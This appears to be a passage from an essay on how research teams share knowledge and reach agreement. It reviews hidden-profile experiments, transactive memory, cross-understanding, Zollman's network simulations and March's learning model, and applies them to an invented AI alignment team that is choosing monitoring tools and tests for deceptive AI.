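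Alignment teams face all three kinds of novelty. If a new AI system breaks a monitoring tool in an unexpected way, the team can probably repair it using what it already knows. If developers start training systems by a different method, some of the team's assumptions about how those systems behave may stop being true. Defining the problem is often the hardest part. Before researchers can test whether a system is deceptive, for example, they have to decide what would count as deception in something that may not have beliefs or intentions like a person's. A team that agrees on a definition early can start running experiments and build on one another's results, but it may spend a year measuring the wrong thing. The studies of tanks, drones and control rooms give little guidance on when a team should settle on a definition.

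## Pooling information and producing ideas

A team that is defining a problem or choosing between explanations needs its members' facts and ideas more than it needs them to coordinate their actions. Social psychologists have studied this kind of work largely separately from the research on crews, mostly by asking small groups of students to agree on an answer to a question. In several of these experiments, what the members had in common led them to the wrong answer.

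### A small hidden profile

Ana, Ben and Chloe, the invented alignment team, have to choose between two tools for monitoring an AI system. Of the eleven relevant facts, all equally important, seven favour Tool A and four favour Tool B, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. All three members know the four facts that favour B and one of the facts that favour A. Each member also knows two other facts in favour of A that the others don't.

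| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | The team together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts for A that everyone knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts for A that only this member knows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Facts for B, which everyone knows | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Balance | 4 to 3 for B | 4 to 3 for B | 4 to 3 for B | 7 to 4 for A |

This is a hidden profile, a decision problem whose best answer becomes clear only when members share facts that each of them alone knows. The numbers come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). If each member mentioned just one of the facts that only he or she knows, everyone would count five facts for A and four for B.

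Stasser and Titus argued that groups often fail to pool what their members know, for two reasons. A fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up than one that three people know, because only that person can mention it. People also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because others expect them to argue for it.

Some made-up probabilities show how much these two tendencies could matter. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. For a fact all three know, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. On average, they would mention 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so the discussion would sound balanced. Now suppose their preference for B raises each member's chance of mentioning a fact to 40% if it favours B and lowers it to 20% if it favours A. They would then mention an average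 of 3.1 facts for B and only 1.7 for A, and would probably leave the meeting surer of B.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus tested their argument on 228 students at Miami University. Groups of four acted as a political caucus and chose the best of three hypothetical candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. (The rest of each description was neutral.)

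In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, a different two for each person. In about half of these groups, the descriptions made B look best to everyone. In the rest, B looked best to two members and C to the other two. Each group still had the full descriptions between them. The researchers had warned everyone that their teammates might have read something different. The students handed back their descriptions before the discussion, so they had to discuss them from memory.

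| What members read | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A | Members who preferred A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full descriptions | 67% | 83% of 18 | 85% |
| Partial descriptions that favoured B | 25% | 24% of 21 | 20% |
| Partial descriptions split between B and C | 21% | 12% of 17 | 17% |

Altogether, only 7 of the 38 groups with partial descriptions (18%) chose A. About 23% of their members had preferred A before discussion, so these groups would have done at least as well by letting a randomly chosen member decide. *Process gains in group decision making* uses a similar baseline, the average quality of members' choices before they talk, to measure what a group could achieve without discussion.

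Most groups chose the candidate who had the most support at the start. In 47 of the 56 groups, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those 47 groups chose that candidate. All seven groups that chose A from partial descriptions included at least two members who had initially preferred A.

Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to discuss the candidates more thoroughly and so discover A. Instead, a slightly smaller share of these groups chose A, although the difference was not statistically significant.

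Before and after the discussion, the students also wrote down what they remembered. In groups with partial descriptions, they remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, but they had already read most of these. They could have learned the winner's bad points from one another, but their recall of these did not significantly improve. In the discussion, they seem mainly to have rehearsed what they already believed.

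Stasser and Titus determined the "best" candidate by counting good and bad points, as rated by another group of students, and they say this candidate need not be the correct choice. A third of the students who read everything initially preferred someone other than A, and they may have had sensible reasons.

The most successful groups were those in which everyone had read exactly the same descriptions, so shared knowledge alone does not explain why groups do badly. Groups had trouble when members shared only part of their knowledge and that part was lopsided.

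### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

"Eight times less likely" could mean that either the chance of success or the odds are eight times lower, and the two differ considerably. If fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time, a chance eight times lower is 10%. Their odds of success are 4:1, and odds eight times lower are 1:2, or a 33% chance. A hidden profile is a serious obstacle on either reading. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the chance of success was about 4.5 times lower with partial descriptions, and the odds were about 22 times lower.

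Adding people does not seem to remove the bias toward discussing shared information. According to the same summary, groups of eight generally talk for longer than groups of three and spend a larger share of the discussion on facts that everyone knows, but they do not necessarily reach better decisions.

*Quality of group decisions by board members* points out that most of this research used undergraduates. Students in an experiment learn their facts shortly before the meeting and have no particular reason to think that theirs are unusual. A specialist has spent years learning things that colleagues don't know, and those colleagues may turn to the specialist when the subject comes up. But a specialist may also find a fact so familiar that it doesn't seem worth mentioning.

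### What helps a group pool its facts

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members knew the same half of the facts, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The groups spent more time on the facts everyone knew, but only the amount they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decisions. Discussing shared facts therefore did no measurable harm in itself, but it used up time in which someone might have mentioned a new one.

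Mentioning a fact may not be enough, though. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to discuss enough information and think about it hard enough, and do both without bias. If Ben already prefers Tool B, he may hear Ana's evidence for Tool A and give it little weight.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* emphasizes that repetition can also mislead people. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each say that Tool B is easy to install, the team may feel that it has heard three reasons to choose Tool B when it has heard only one.

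Members are more likely to bring up what only they know if someone has asked them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. This finding comes from a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, as summarized in PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*. According to the same summary, groups whose members disagree also share more of these facts. This is slightly at odds with the caucus experiment, where splitting a group between B and C didn't help it find A. Perhaps the split groups did share more, but not enough to change anyone's mind.

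Groups may also pool information better when their members know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a criminal case from the evidence. When everyone had the same evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each person held clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two members knew each other did better. The researchers found that strangers tended to add up their opinions, whereas people who knew each other pooled their information.

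People who have worked together may have a better teamwork model, in that they know what to ask each other and how a colleague will react to odd news, although knowing each other isn't the same as sharing a mental model. Salas, Sims and Burke (2005) argue in *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?* that trust matters here because members may keep information to themselves if they fear looking incompetent. A good understanding of how to work together might therefore make up for a team's uneven knowledge of its task, although Gruenfeld and colleagues did not test this directly.

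### Answers that fit the group's framing

A group that has pooled all its facts still has to interpret them. The social psychologist Scott Tindale and his colleagues study shared task representations, which are ways of framing a problem that group members have in common. They propose that people find an answer easier to defend when it fits the framing everyone in the group already accepts, even when the answer is wrong.

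For example, five researchers might have a test for deceptive AI systems that flags 90% of deceptive systems and 10% of honest ones. One system in a hundred is deceptive. The test flags a system, and the group has to estimate how likely it is to be deceptive.

Two of the five people say a flagged system has a 90% chance of being deceptive, because the test is 90% accurate. The other three correctly say about 8%. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 are deceptive and the test flags 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 honest ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged systems are deceptive. All five are used to thinking of a test as more or less reliable, so the two can defend their answer in one sentence. The other three have to persuade them to start from the number of honest systems, which may sound like a change of subject. If all five were used to counting cases this way, the right answer would be the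 easy one to defend, and even one person who had it might persuade the others.

Tindale and colleagues report a similar result from their experiments in a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. They write that incorrect minorities can win over correct majorities on some decision tasks, and cite a 1996 study as an example. This is striking because groups usually choose the option with the most initial support, as they nearly always did in the caucus experiment.

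Like early work on shared mental models, this idea would be circular if researchers inferred a group's framing from the answer the group chose. Tindale and colleagues say they used it to predict when groups would do better or worse than individuals, which is the right kind of test.

Minorities can also use a shared framing to argue for an unpopular view. Smith, Dykema-Engblade and colleagues (2000), in *Asymmetrical Social Influence in Freely Interacting Groups Discussing the Death Penalty*, found that minorities who argued against the prevailing opinion had more influence than those who argued for it, the opposite of earlier findings. After analysing the conversations and lists of members' thoughts, they suggested that these minorities may have been appealing to a broader belief that the whole group held. Because the death penalty has no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether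 the groups reached better conclusions.

A group can acquire a common framing without anyone arguing for it. Tindale and colleagues review the research on this in a chapter of Hogg and Tindale's *Blackwell Handbook of Social Psychology* (2001). In an experiment by Muzafer Sherif (1936), people in a dark room judged aloud how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, yet within a few trials the judgements in each group had largely converged. The chapter also describes evidence that speakers adjust what they say to suit their audience, and that their own views then shift towards what they said. A researcher who keeps presenting a half-formed idea in terms that colleagues will accept may come to believe it more firmly without any new evidence.

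### Confidence and common errors

Groups often follow whoever sounds most confident. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, tested this strategy on questions with two possible answers. He formed virtual pairs, whose members never met, and used the more confident person's answer as the pair's answer. The pairs did better than their better member on questions that most people got right, but following the more confident person made the answers less accurate on questions that most people got wrong.

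Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how common an answer is rather than whether it is correct. If most people are drawn to the same wrong answer, those who give it will also tend to feel sure of it. A team with a common misconception therefore can't rely on low confidence among its members as a warning.

Sharing a misconception also takes away one of the benefits of having several people make an estimate. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, explain this benefit with an idea called bracketing. Averaging estimates reduces error only when some are too high and others too low. If a project will take ten months and two people estimate 8 and 14, they are wrong by 2 and 4 months, or 3 on average, but the average of their estimates is 11, which is wrong by only 1. If they had guessed 12 and 14, their individual errors would have been the same size, but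 the average would have been 13, which is wrong by 3.

People who hold the same mental model are presumably more likely to err on the same side. If two engineers both forget to allow for testing, both will underestimate, and their average will be too low. Tindale and Winget don't discuss shared mental models in this context, but the inference follows fairly directly from how averages work.

A team can protect what independence it has by collecting estimates before anyone discusses them. In the Delphi technique, experts give their estimates separately and a facilitator summarizes the answers. Members have only limited exchange with each other, which reduces the pressure to conform but gives a member with an unusual insight little opportunity to explain it. Collecting separate estimates would not help Ana, Ben and Chloe, who would all vote for Tool B.

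### Open challenge

Kellermanns and colleagues (2008) examined whether the effect of shared mental models on decision quality depends on constructive confrontation, in which members openly challenge one another's views. It might, because someone who asks "What do we know against Tool B?" invites others to share facts they would otherwise leave unsaid. Members with similar models may also need fewer words to explain an objection, which would make it easier to challenge a colleague. If they rarely challenge anyone, their similarity could leave them with little to discuss, which is how Santos and colleagues think teams become closed-minded.

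Salas and colleagues note that team members who don't trust each other are more likely to interpret disagreement as a deliberate attempt to do harm, and to respond in kind.

Members of a trusting team can challenge each other and still miss a bad framing, because people who all take it for granted may not see that there is anything to question. The researchers with the 90% accurate test, for example, could argue for an hour about whether its accuracy is really 90% or 85% without anyone asking how many systems are honest.

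### Whether shared models reduce creativity

Differences between members seem even more valuable when a team has to think of options rather than choose between them. Salas and colleagues count shared mental models among the requirements of good teamwork, but they warn that a team whose members had exactly the same models would have fewer alternative solutions to draw on and would adapt less well. They recommend models that are similar and compatible enough to direct everyone towards the same goals.

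The warning makes sense arithmetically. If a problem has 40 possible solutions and three people each think of 10, they will produce only 10 different ones between them if they think identically, and about 23 if each person's ideas are a random selection from the 40 (40 × (1 − 0.75³)). Real teams fall somewhere between these two cases.

However, this passage in Salas and colleagues is a remark about adaptability, based on earlier theory, and they report no experiment on creativity. The more direct evidence suggests the opposite. In a 2015 study, Santos, Uitdewilligen and Passos linked shared mental models to less conflict within teams and more creativity. Santos's thesis on business-game teams, mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion, though the two may share some data.

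The warning and these findings could both be right, because creative work requires recognizing and developing promising ideas as well as having them. A team whose members have very different models may produce 23 ideas and then be unable to agree on what makes one good, while a team with 12 ideas and a common standard gets one of them to work. If conflict prevents teams from developing their ideas, similar models could help by reducing it.

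The amount of similarity may also matter. Salas and colleagues described models that match exactly, and even Lim and Klein's identically trained infantry sections fell far short of that. More similarity might well make ordinary teams more creative, even if perfect similarity would make them less creative. Testing this would require teams whose members think much more alike than those in most studies.

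The link between similarity and creativity is also only a correlation. Teams that get along may both think more alike and feel freer to suggest unusual ideas. Independent judges who counted the ideas and rated their originality would provide better evidence.

### Different things to have in common

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings disappears once it is clear what the members of each group had in common.

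| Research | What members had in common | How the researchers knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stasser and Titus | Particular facts about the options | They decided who read what | Groups did well when everyone had all the facts, and badly when the common facts were lopsided |
| Tindale and colleagues | A way of framing the problem | They inferred it from the type of task and group | A wrong minority could prevail on some tasks |
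| Gruenfeld and colleagues | Acquaintance with one another | They formed groups of strangers and acquaintances | Acquaintances did better with divided clues |
| Santos, Uitdewilligen and Passos | Similar mental models | They measured similarity | More similar teams had less conflict and more creativity |

Only the work in the last row concerns shared mental models in the sense used in most research on crews. This helps explain how hidden-profile groups can do so badly even though shared mental models were associated with better performance in the decision-making teams that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus analysed.

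Two people can share a mental model but know different facts. Ana, Ben and Chloe might agree completely about what makes a monitoring tool good (for example, that it catches most deceptive behaviour and raises few false alarms) while each knows different test results. Their agreement would help them weigh the results once somebody had mentioned them. They might also know the same facts but disagree about whether false alarms matter, and then pooling more information would not settle which tool to choose.

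The experiments by Stasser and Titus leave open whether teams with more similar models are better at solving hidden profiles. Similar models could help members see why a colleague's fact is important, but could also make them assume that their colleagues already know what they know. A researcher could test this by measuring how similarly members understand the criteria for a decision, then dividing the facts among them and recording which ones they mention.

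## How research groups divide knowledge and reach agreement

The students in the caucus experiment knew that their teammates might have read different facts, but not who had read what. Colleagues in a laboratory usually know who knows what, so when a result looks odd, they can ask the person who prepared the samples or the one who understands the statistics. A research group can leave much of its knowledge with individual members, as long as the others know whom to ask.

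If one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other keeps track of the insurance, neither has to remember both. The psychologist Daniel Wegner described this arrangement in 1985, and researchers first studied it in couples and families.

### Knowing who knows what

Wegner's idea is now called a transactive memory system, in which group members hold different knowledge and share an understanding of who knows what. Psychologists describe it in three stages: encoding, storage and retrieval.

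In a group testing a new drug, encoding is when members learn one another's specialties and pass new information to the right person, so an article about doses goes to the pharmacologist. During storage, the pharmacologist keeps up with the subject and the others remember only that she does. During retrieval, someone with a question about doses asks her or a colleague who knows she is the expert. Her colleagues will trust her more next time if her answer turns out to be right, and may revise their idea of what she knows if it is wrong.

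Dividing expertise can greatly reduce how much a group has to learn. Suppose a project needs twelve kinds of expertise and has four members. If everyone learns all twelve, the group has 48 to learn in total, but if each member learns three different ones, it has only 12. The drawback is that when someone leaves, the group loses three kinds of expertise that nobody else has.

This is close to the opposite of giving everyone the same taskwork model. But members still need to share part of a teamwork model, because they have to agree about who knows what. If two people each assume that the other is checking the data for errors, nobody checks it.

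Some of the evidence comes from experiments that controlled how group members learned about one another. Liang and colleagues (1995) trained some groups together and the members of other groups separately. The groups trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. They might have done better only because they had got to know and like each other, so a later study gave separately trained groups a team-building exercise. These groups still did worse than those trained together.

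Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) removed contact between members altogether and instead gave them a ranking of their teammates' skills before the group started work. This improved both transactive memory and performance, so knowing who is good at what seems to help by itself. But these groups had a set task with a known procedure, whereas a research group may not know in advance which skills its problem will require.

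Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly use a questionnaire by Kyle Lewis on specialization, coordination and credibility (whether members trust one another's expertise). These are indirect signs that a transactive memory system is working. A team that works smoothly for some other reason could also score well on coordination. The correlations given earlier between transactive memory and performance are therefore harder to interpret, because a question about smooth coordination partly measures performance.

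A transactive memory system also depends on people asking each other for help. A biologist who doesn't realize that a result could be a statistical artefact has no reason to visit the statistician, and the statistician may not know there is anything to look at. Lewis and Herndon (2011) suggest that groups gain little from transactive memory if their task can't be split up or needs little specialized knowledge. For example, deciding what a large experiment would prove is hard to split up, even though the work of running it divides easily.

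### Understanding a colleague without agreeing

When work can't be divided, team members may need to know how their colleagues think as well as what they know. Huber and Lewis (2010) call this kind of knowledge cross-understanding. A team has high cross-understanding if each member understands the others' mental models, whether or not those models are alike.

For Huber and Lewis, a person's model includes factual knowledge, beliefs about cause and effect, sensitivities to particular issues, and preferences. The online appendix to *Getting to Know You*, a study of student teams, illustrates these with driving. A driver may know that cars need a yearly inspection, believe that speeding on a wet road causes skids, be nervous about speeding after a recent encounter with the police, and prefer environmentally friendly cars. A passenger who knows all this can predict how the driver will behave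 without sharing the nervousness or the preference.

Ana and Chloe, from the invented alignment team, disagree about whether interpretability tools will expose deception or end up making it more skilful. If Ana understands Chloe's view, even without sharing it, she can plan an experiment that would show which of them is right, or at least avoid one that Chloe would find worthless.

The three ideas make different demands on a team:

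| | What members need to know | What they can disagree about | A typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared mental model | Much the same things about the work | Little that matters for coordination | Everyone makes the same mistake |
| Transactive memory system | Their own specialty, and who knows the rest | Anything except who knows what | Nobody asks the right person |
| Cross-understanding | How each colleague thinks | The work itself | Members wrongly believe that they understand each other |

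A team could measure cross-understanding with the Pathfinder method described earlier. Ana would rate pairs of concepts twice, once for herself and once as she expects Ben to rate them. Suppose her guess produces a network of six links, five of which are also in Ben's actual six-link network. The guess scores 5 / (12 − 5) = 0.71, while the similarity between her own network and Ben's is only 0.375, so she understands Ben much better than she agrees with him.

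Researchers have mostly taken a simpler approach. Janardhanan, Lewis and colleagues (2019) asked 859 business students in 163 teams to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they understood each teammate's knowledge, beliefs, sensitivities and preferences. The teams ran companies in a simulation with eight competitive rounds. The students gave their ratings about halfway through, and the researchers recorded each company's results four weeks later.

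Teams with higher cross-understanding did better, with a correlation of 0.21. If both scores follow a normal distribution, then of two randomly chosen teams, the one with higher cross-understanding would do better about 57% of the time. Members of these teams also did slightly better when they later ran a company alone (a correlation of 0.10). Janardhanan and colleagues suggest that people learn more when they can hear a colleague's ideas and still organize the subject in their own way.

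The ratings measure whether students felt they understood one another, but not whether they were right. Questionnaires on perceived similarity have the same weakness. The teams also saw their results after each round, so a team that was already winning may have felt its members understood each other well.

Members also understood one another better in teams that cared more about learning, and these teams then performed better. This indirect benefit of caring about learning was clear when members had little desire to prove their competence, but not clearly above zero when that desire was strong. People who want to look competent may avoid asking questions that would reveal how a colleague thinks, because asking means admitting that they don't know.

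In *Being open matters*, Meslec and Graff (2015) studied teams somewhat closer to research groups. The 156 participants formed 37 student teams that carried out research projects in organizations. Teams that were more open to different ways of thinking performed better, and cross-understanding helped to explain this. Reflecting on how the team communicated also helped through cross-understanding, but was otherwise associated with worse performance. Perhaps these conversations take time from the project and help only when members come to understand one another better. With 37 teams, the estimate is too uncertain to show how much reflection is worthwhile.

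Cross-understanding also becomes harder to maintain as a team grows. In a team of four, each person has three colleagues to understand, which makes 12 one-way relationships. A team of ten has 90. Large groups may therefore have to settle for good cross-understanding among the people who work together most closely.

### Solving different problems

Specialists may define a problem differently without realizing it. In *Representational gaps, information processing, and conflict in functionally diverse teams*, Cronin and Weingart (2007) call this difference a representational gap. They argue that these gaps are more likely when team members come from different specialties, and that the gaps lead to conflict because the members are trying to solve incompatible problems.

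Suppose an engineer and a nurse have to improve the alarm on a heart monitor. The engineer takes this to mean that the alarm should miss fewer emergencies, and makes it more sensitive. But the alarm already goes off too often, and the nurse thinks the task is to get staff to stop ignoring it. Each change the engineer counts as progress makes the nurse's problem worse. They may argue for weeks about the right setting before either says what they think the alarm is for.

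A good transactive memory system would not prevent this. The engineer knows the nurse is the expert on hospital wards, and the nurse knows the engineer understands the sensor. Each can ask the other for facts and get correct answers.

In *Conflict across representational gaps*, Cronin and Weingart (2019) trace these gaps to assumptions that a speaker makes and a listener does not. They think the resulting conflict can help people learn if they reconcile their assumptions, but that it more often turns from an informative debate into a divisive argument. This may be because someone who hasn't noticed the gap looks for another reason why a colleague keeps resisting a suggestion that seems sensible. For example, a nurse may conclude that an engineer doesn't care about staff, while the engineer may conclude that the nurse is afraid of technology.

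Solving this problem does not necessarily require specialists to think alike. *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* distinguishes general differences between members from fundamental incompatibilities in how they see the problem and its possible solutions, and argues that it is the incompatibilities that make teams worse at combining what they know. Wudaru and Prencipe (2026) likewise treat representational gaps, which they extend to routines and goals, as a lasting obstacle to coordination in diverse teams. The engineer and the nurse could keep their different expertise if they agreed on one aim, such as reducing the time between the start of an emergency and a nurse arriving. A more sensitive alarm would then count as an improvement only if staff still responded to it.

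The 2007 paper is a theoretical argument, and the alarm example is made up. It is plausible that gaps often go unnoticed, but this is hard to study because asking each member to define the problem may draw their attention to the gaps.

### Inside working laboratories

Studies of students running imaginary companies provide only limited evidence about scientists. In *How scientists really reason* (1995), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar described observing molecular biology laboratories at an American university and recording meetings where researchers discussed their latest results.

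The researchers did much of their reasoning together. Unexpected results were common. The researcher who got one might blame a mistake in the procedure, and colleagues would then question that explanation or suggest another. They often drew analogies to other experiments, mostly ones close to their own field.

Dunbar also compared two laboratories that ran into a similar technical problem. Members of the first had varied backgrounds and soon solved it by comparing it with problems they had seen before. Members of the second had much the same expertise. They made few such comparisons and took far longer, changing one thing after another in the experiment.

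The comparison supports the idea that differences in experience help a group find explanations, but it involves only two laboratories, which may have differed in other ways. Dunbar did not measure anyone's mental model. Members of the varied group had different experience, but they could follow one another's analogies, presumably because they all understood the basics of molecular biology.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), a review by the United States National Academies, concluded that team processes, including a shared understanding of goals and roles, are related to team effectiveness. It recommended that science teams apply research on teams in other fields. Much of that research came from the military, business and health care. The recommendation therefore depends on science teams resembling those teams in the relevant ways, and the review adds little independent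 evidence that they do.

A shared understanding of goals and roles is also a modest requirement, since the members of Dunbar's varied laboratory could have had it while disagreeing about what a result meant.

### A model of researchers who agree too soon

Even if scientists understand each other perfectly, they may agree before they have enough evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility with a computer simulation in a 2007 paper. Unlike real researchers, the simulated ones have no specialties, make no arguments and never misunderstand one another.

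Each researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods. Everyone knows that the old method works half the time. The new method is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better, and uses the new method if that belief is above 50%. After each round, researchers see their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

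Everyone already knows how well the old method works, so only trials of the new method provide new information. If all the researchers go back to the old method, they stop producing evidence that could change their minds, so they never return to the new one, even if it is better.

### A short run

Suppose four researchers, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan, each try their preferred method ten times per round. The new method works 60% of the time, but they don't know whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. Each success with the new method is 1.5 times as likely if the rate is 60% (0.6 / 0.4), so it multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 1.5. Each failure divides those odds by 1.5.

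All four start with a belief of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, so they all try the new method. In the first round, Ana is unlucky and succeeds only 2 times out of 10. Ben and Dan succeed 5 times each and Chloe 6 times.

If all four researchers see every result, they pool 18 successes and 22 failures. The four extra failures divide the odds by 1.5 four times, from 1.5 to about 0.3, so each researcher's belief falls to 0.23. All four abandon the new method, and since nobody tests it any more, their beliefs stay at 0.23 permanently. Each researcher drew a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. Results at least this bad would occur in about one first round in 25.

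Now suppose they sit in a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours. Ana and Chloe both see Ben's and Dan's results, but not each other's. After the first round, every trial of the new method succeeds exactly 6 times out of 10, its average.

| After round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
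| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The group recovers because Chloe never hears about Ana's bad luck and carries on alone. Her results persuade Ben and Dan to return after round 3, and their results persuade Ana to return after round 5.

The example is chosen to show the mechanism, and a ring can also fail. If Chloe had succeeded only 3 times in the second round, which happens about 4% of the time, her belief would have fallen to 0.40 and she would have given up too. The ring is also slower, taking five rounds to bring everyone back, while everyone in a fully connected group with ordinary luck would have been confident after one or two.

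Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, which covered groups of three to ten researchers and every possible network of six. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better method.

### Where the advantage disappears

Zollman's simulated researchers faced a very hard problem because the new method worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In 1,000 trials, the new method would produce one extra success on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16.

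*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Rings had an advantage over fully connected groups only when the methods were nearly equal, the group was small, and each researcher collected little data per round.

With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable when the new method worked 51% of the time. At 52.5%, the difference was zero because everyone could tell which method was better, so restricting communication only slowed them down.

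In large groups, the ring can be much slower than the fully connected network. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the ring found it in every run. But the connected group needed about 20 rounds on average, while the ring needed 1,977. Few people would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

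Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the advantage reverse in this model, but other models do favour more communication. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. When they do this often enough, a fully connected group does better than a ring. For example, if Ana and her colleagues in the short run above had kept testing the new method now and then, they would have discovered their mistake and told each other at once. A model by Holman and Bruner (2015) includes biased participants who try to sway the others, and connected groups do better there too.

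In an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was harder. Rosenstock and colleagues mention this result and one other experiment, but still think their own findings should reduce confidence that the effect is common in real science. We don't know which of these models, if any, resembles a particular group of researchers.

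A single research team is small and often has little data. Its members usually do not know whether their options are nearly equal, because they run the experiment to find out how the options compare.

### The ulcer case

Zollman's best-known historical example is the search for the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. On the usual account, his study persuaded the whole field to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. His method could not detect *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s to be the main cause. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, some might have kept looking.

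Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested this account in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by analysing English-language publications from the ten years before Palmer's study. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others had failed to reproduce their results. Treatments that reduced stomach acid, including surgery to cut the nerve that controls it, seemed to work.

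Zollman's model also doesn't fit the ulcer case very well, because researchers weren't choosing between two options. By the 1940s, many of them thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and personality. Radomski and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to find a better example of free communication leading a science astray. The mechanism is still possible, but it has lost its main historical support.

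### Learning from the newcomer

The organization theorist James March described a related danger in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), also using a simulation. In his model, an organization has a "code" of accepted beliefs and procedures, which its members gradually adopt. The code in turn changes to match the beliefs of members who are more accurate than the code.

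Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's handbook recommends one way of storing samples and a new researcher knows a better one. If she adopts the handbook's method in her first week, her colleagues will never find out about hers. If she takes a few months to adapt, they may notice that her samples last longer and revise the handbook.

In March's simulations, organizations whose members slowly adopted the code, meaning the organization's shared beliefs, ended up with more accurate beliefs. Some turnover could also help when members learned quickly, because newcomers knew some things that were not yet in the code, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced.

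In both March's model and Zollman's, a period of disagreement helps, but for different reasons. In Zollman's model, people who agree too soon stop collecting evidence about the rejected method. In March's model, members don't run experiments. They lose something one of them already knew, because everyone adopts the official belief before the organization can learn from that member. A laboratory could have either problem without the other. It might test every option thoroughly and still ignore its newcomers, or listen carefully to newcomers and drop each new method after one bad week.

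### Keeping an option alive

Rosenstock and colleagues point to better ways to improve research than hiding results from other researchers, which makes little sense, especially when data are scarce. For example, some researchers could continue with the less promising method, or the group could require more evidence before anyone rejects it.

Requiring more evidence before deciding could make early mistakes much less likely. If all four researchers share everything and decide after one round, they will wrongly abandon the new method about 7% of the time. If they agree to try it for five rounds before deciding, they will have 200 results instead of 40, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. However, they will run another 160 trials of the new method even if it is worse.

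Alternatively, Chloe could agree to test the new method while the others return to the old one. Everyone would see her results, so they would recover from Ana's bad luck without keeping anything from each other. The four would divide their work much as specialists do, except that Chloe's task would be to pursue an option the others doubt.

Such persistence can also go too far. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that either limited communication or very firm initial beliefs could preserve useful disagreement. According to the passages collected in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warned that combining the two makes disagreement last too long, and the group does worse than with either alone. Chloe and her colleagues would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand on what results would make her stop.

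## What alignment teams share and where they disagree

It is easier to find out what alignment researchers believe than how closely teammates agree. Their teams publish threat models and research plans, and a few people have interviewed or surveyed researchers across the field. These sources record opinions and plans, so nobody can compare them with the similarity scores of infantry sections or flight crews.

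### From a story of harm to an experiment

Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* splits a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to catastrophe. A team needs the development model so that its solutions apply to systems people actually build, and the risk model to know what those solutions must prevent. Both models have to describe the same system. If a team expects powerful AI to be a language model that learned from human writing, but bases its risk model on an imaginary machine that learned everything by trial and error, it may solve a problem the language model doesn't have.

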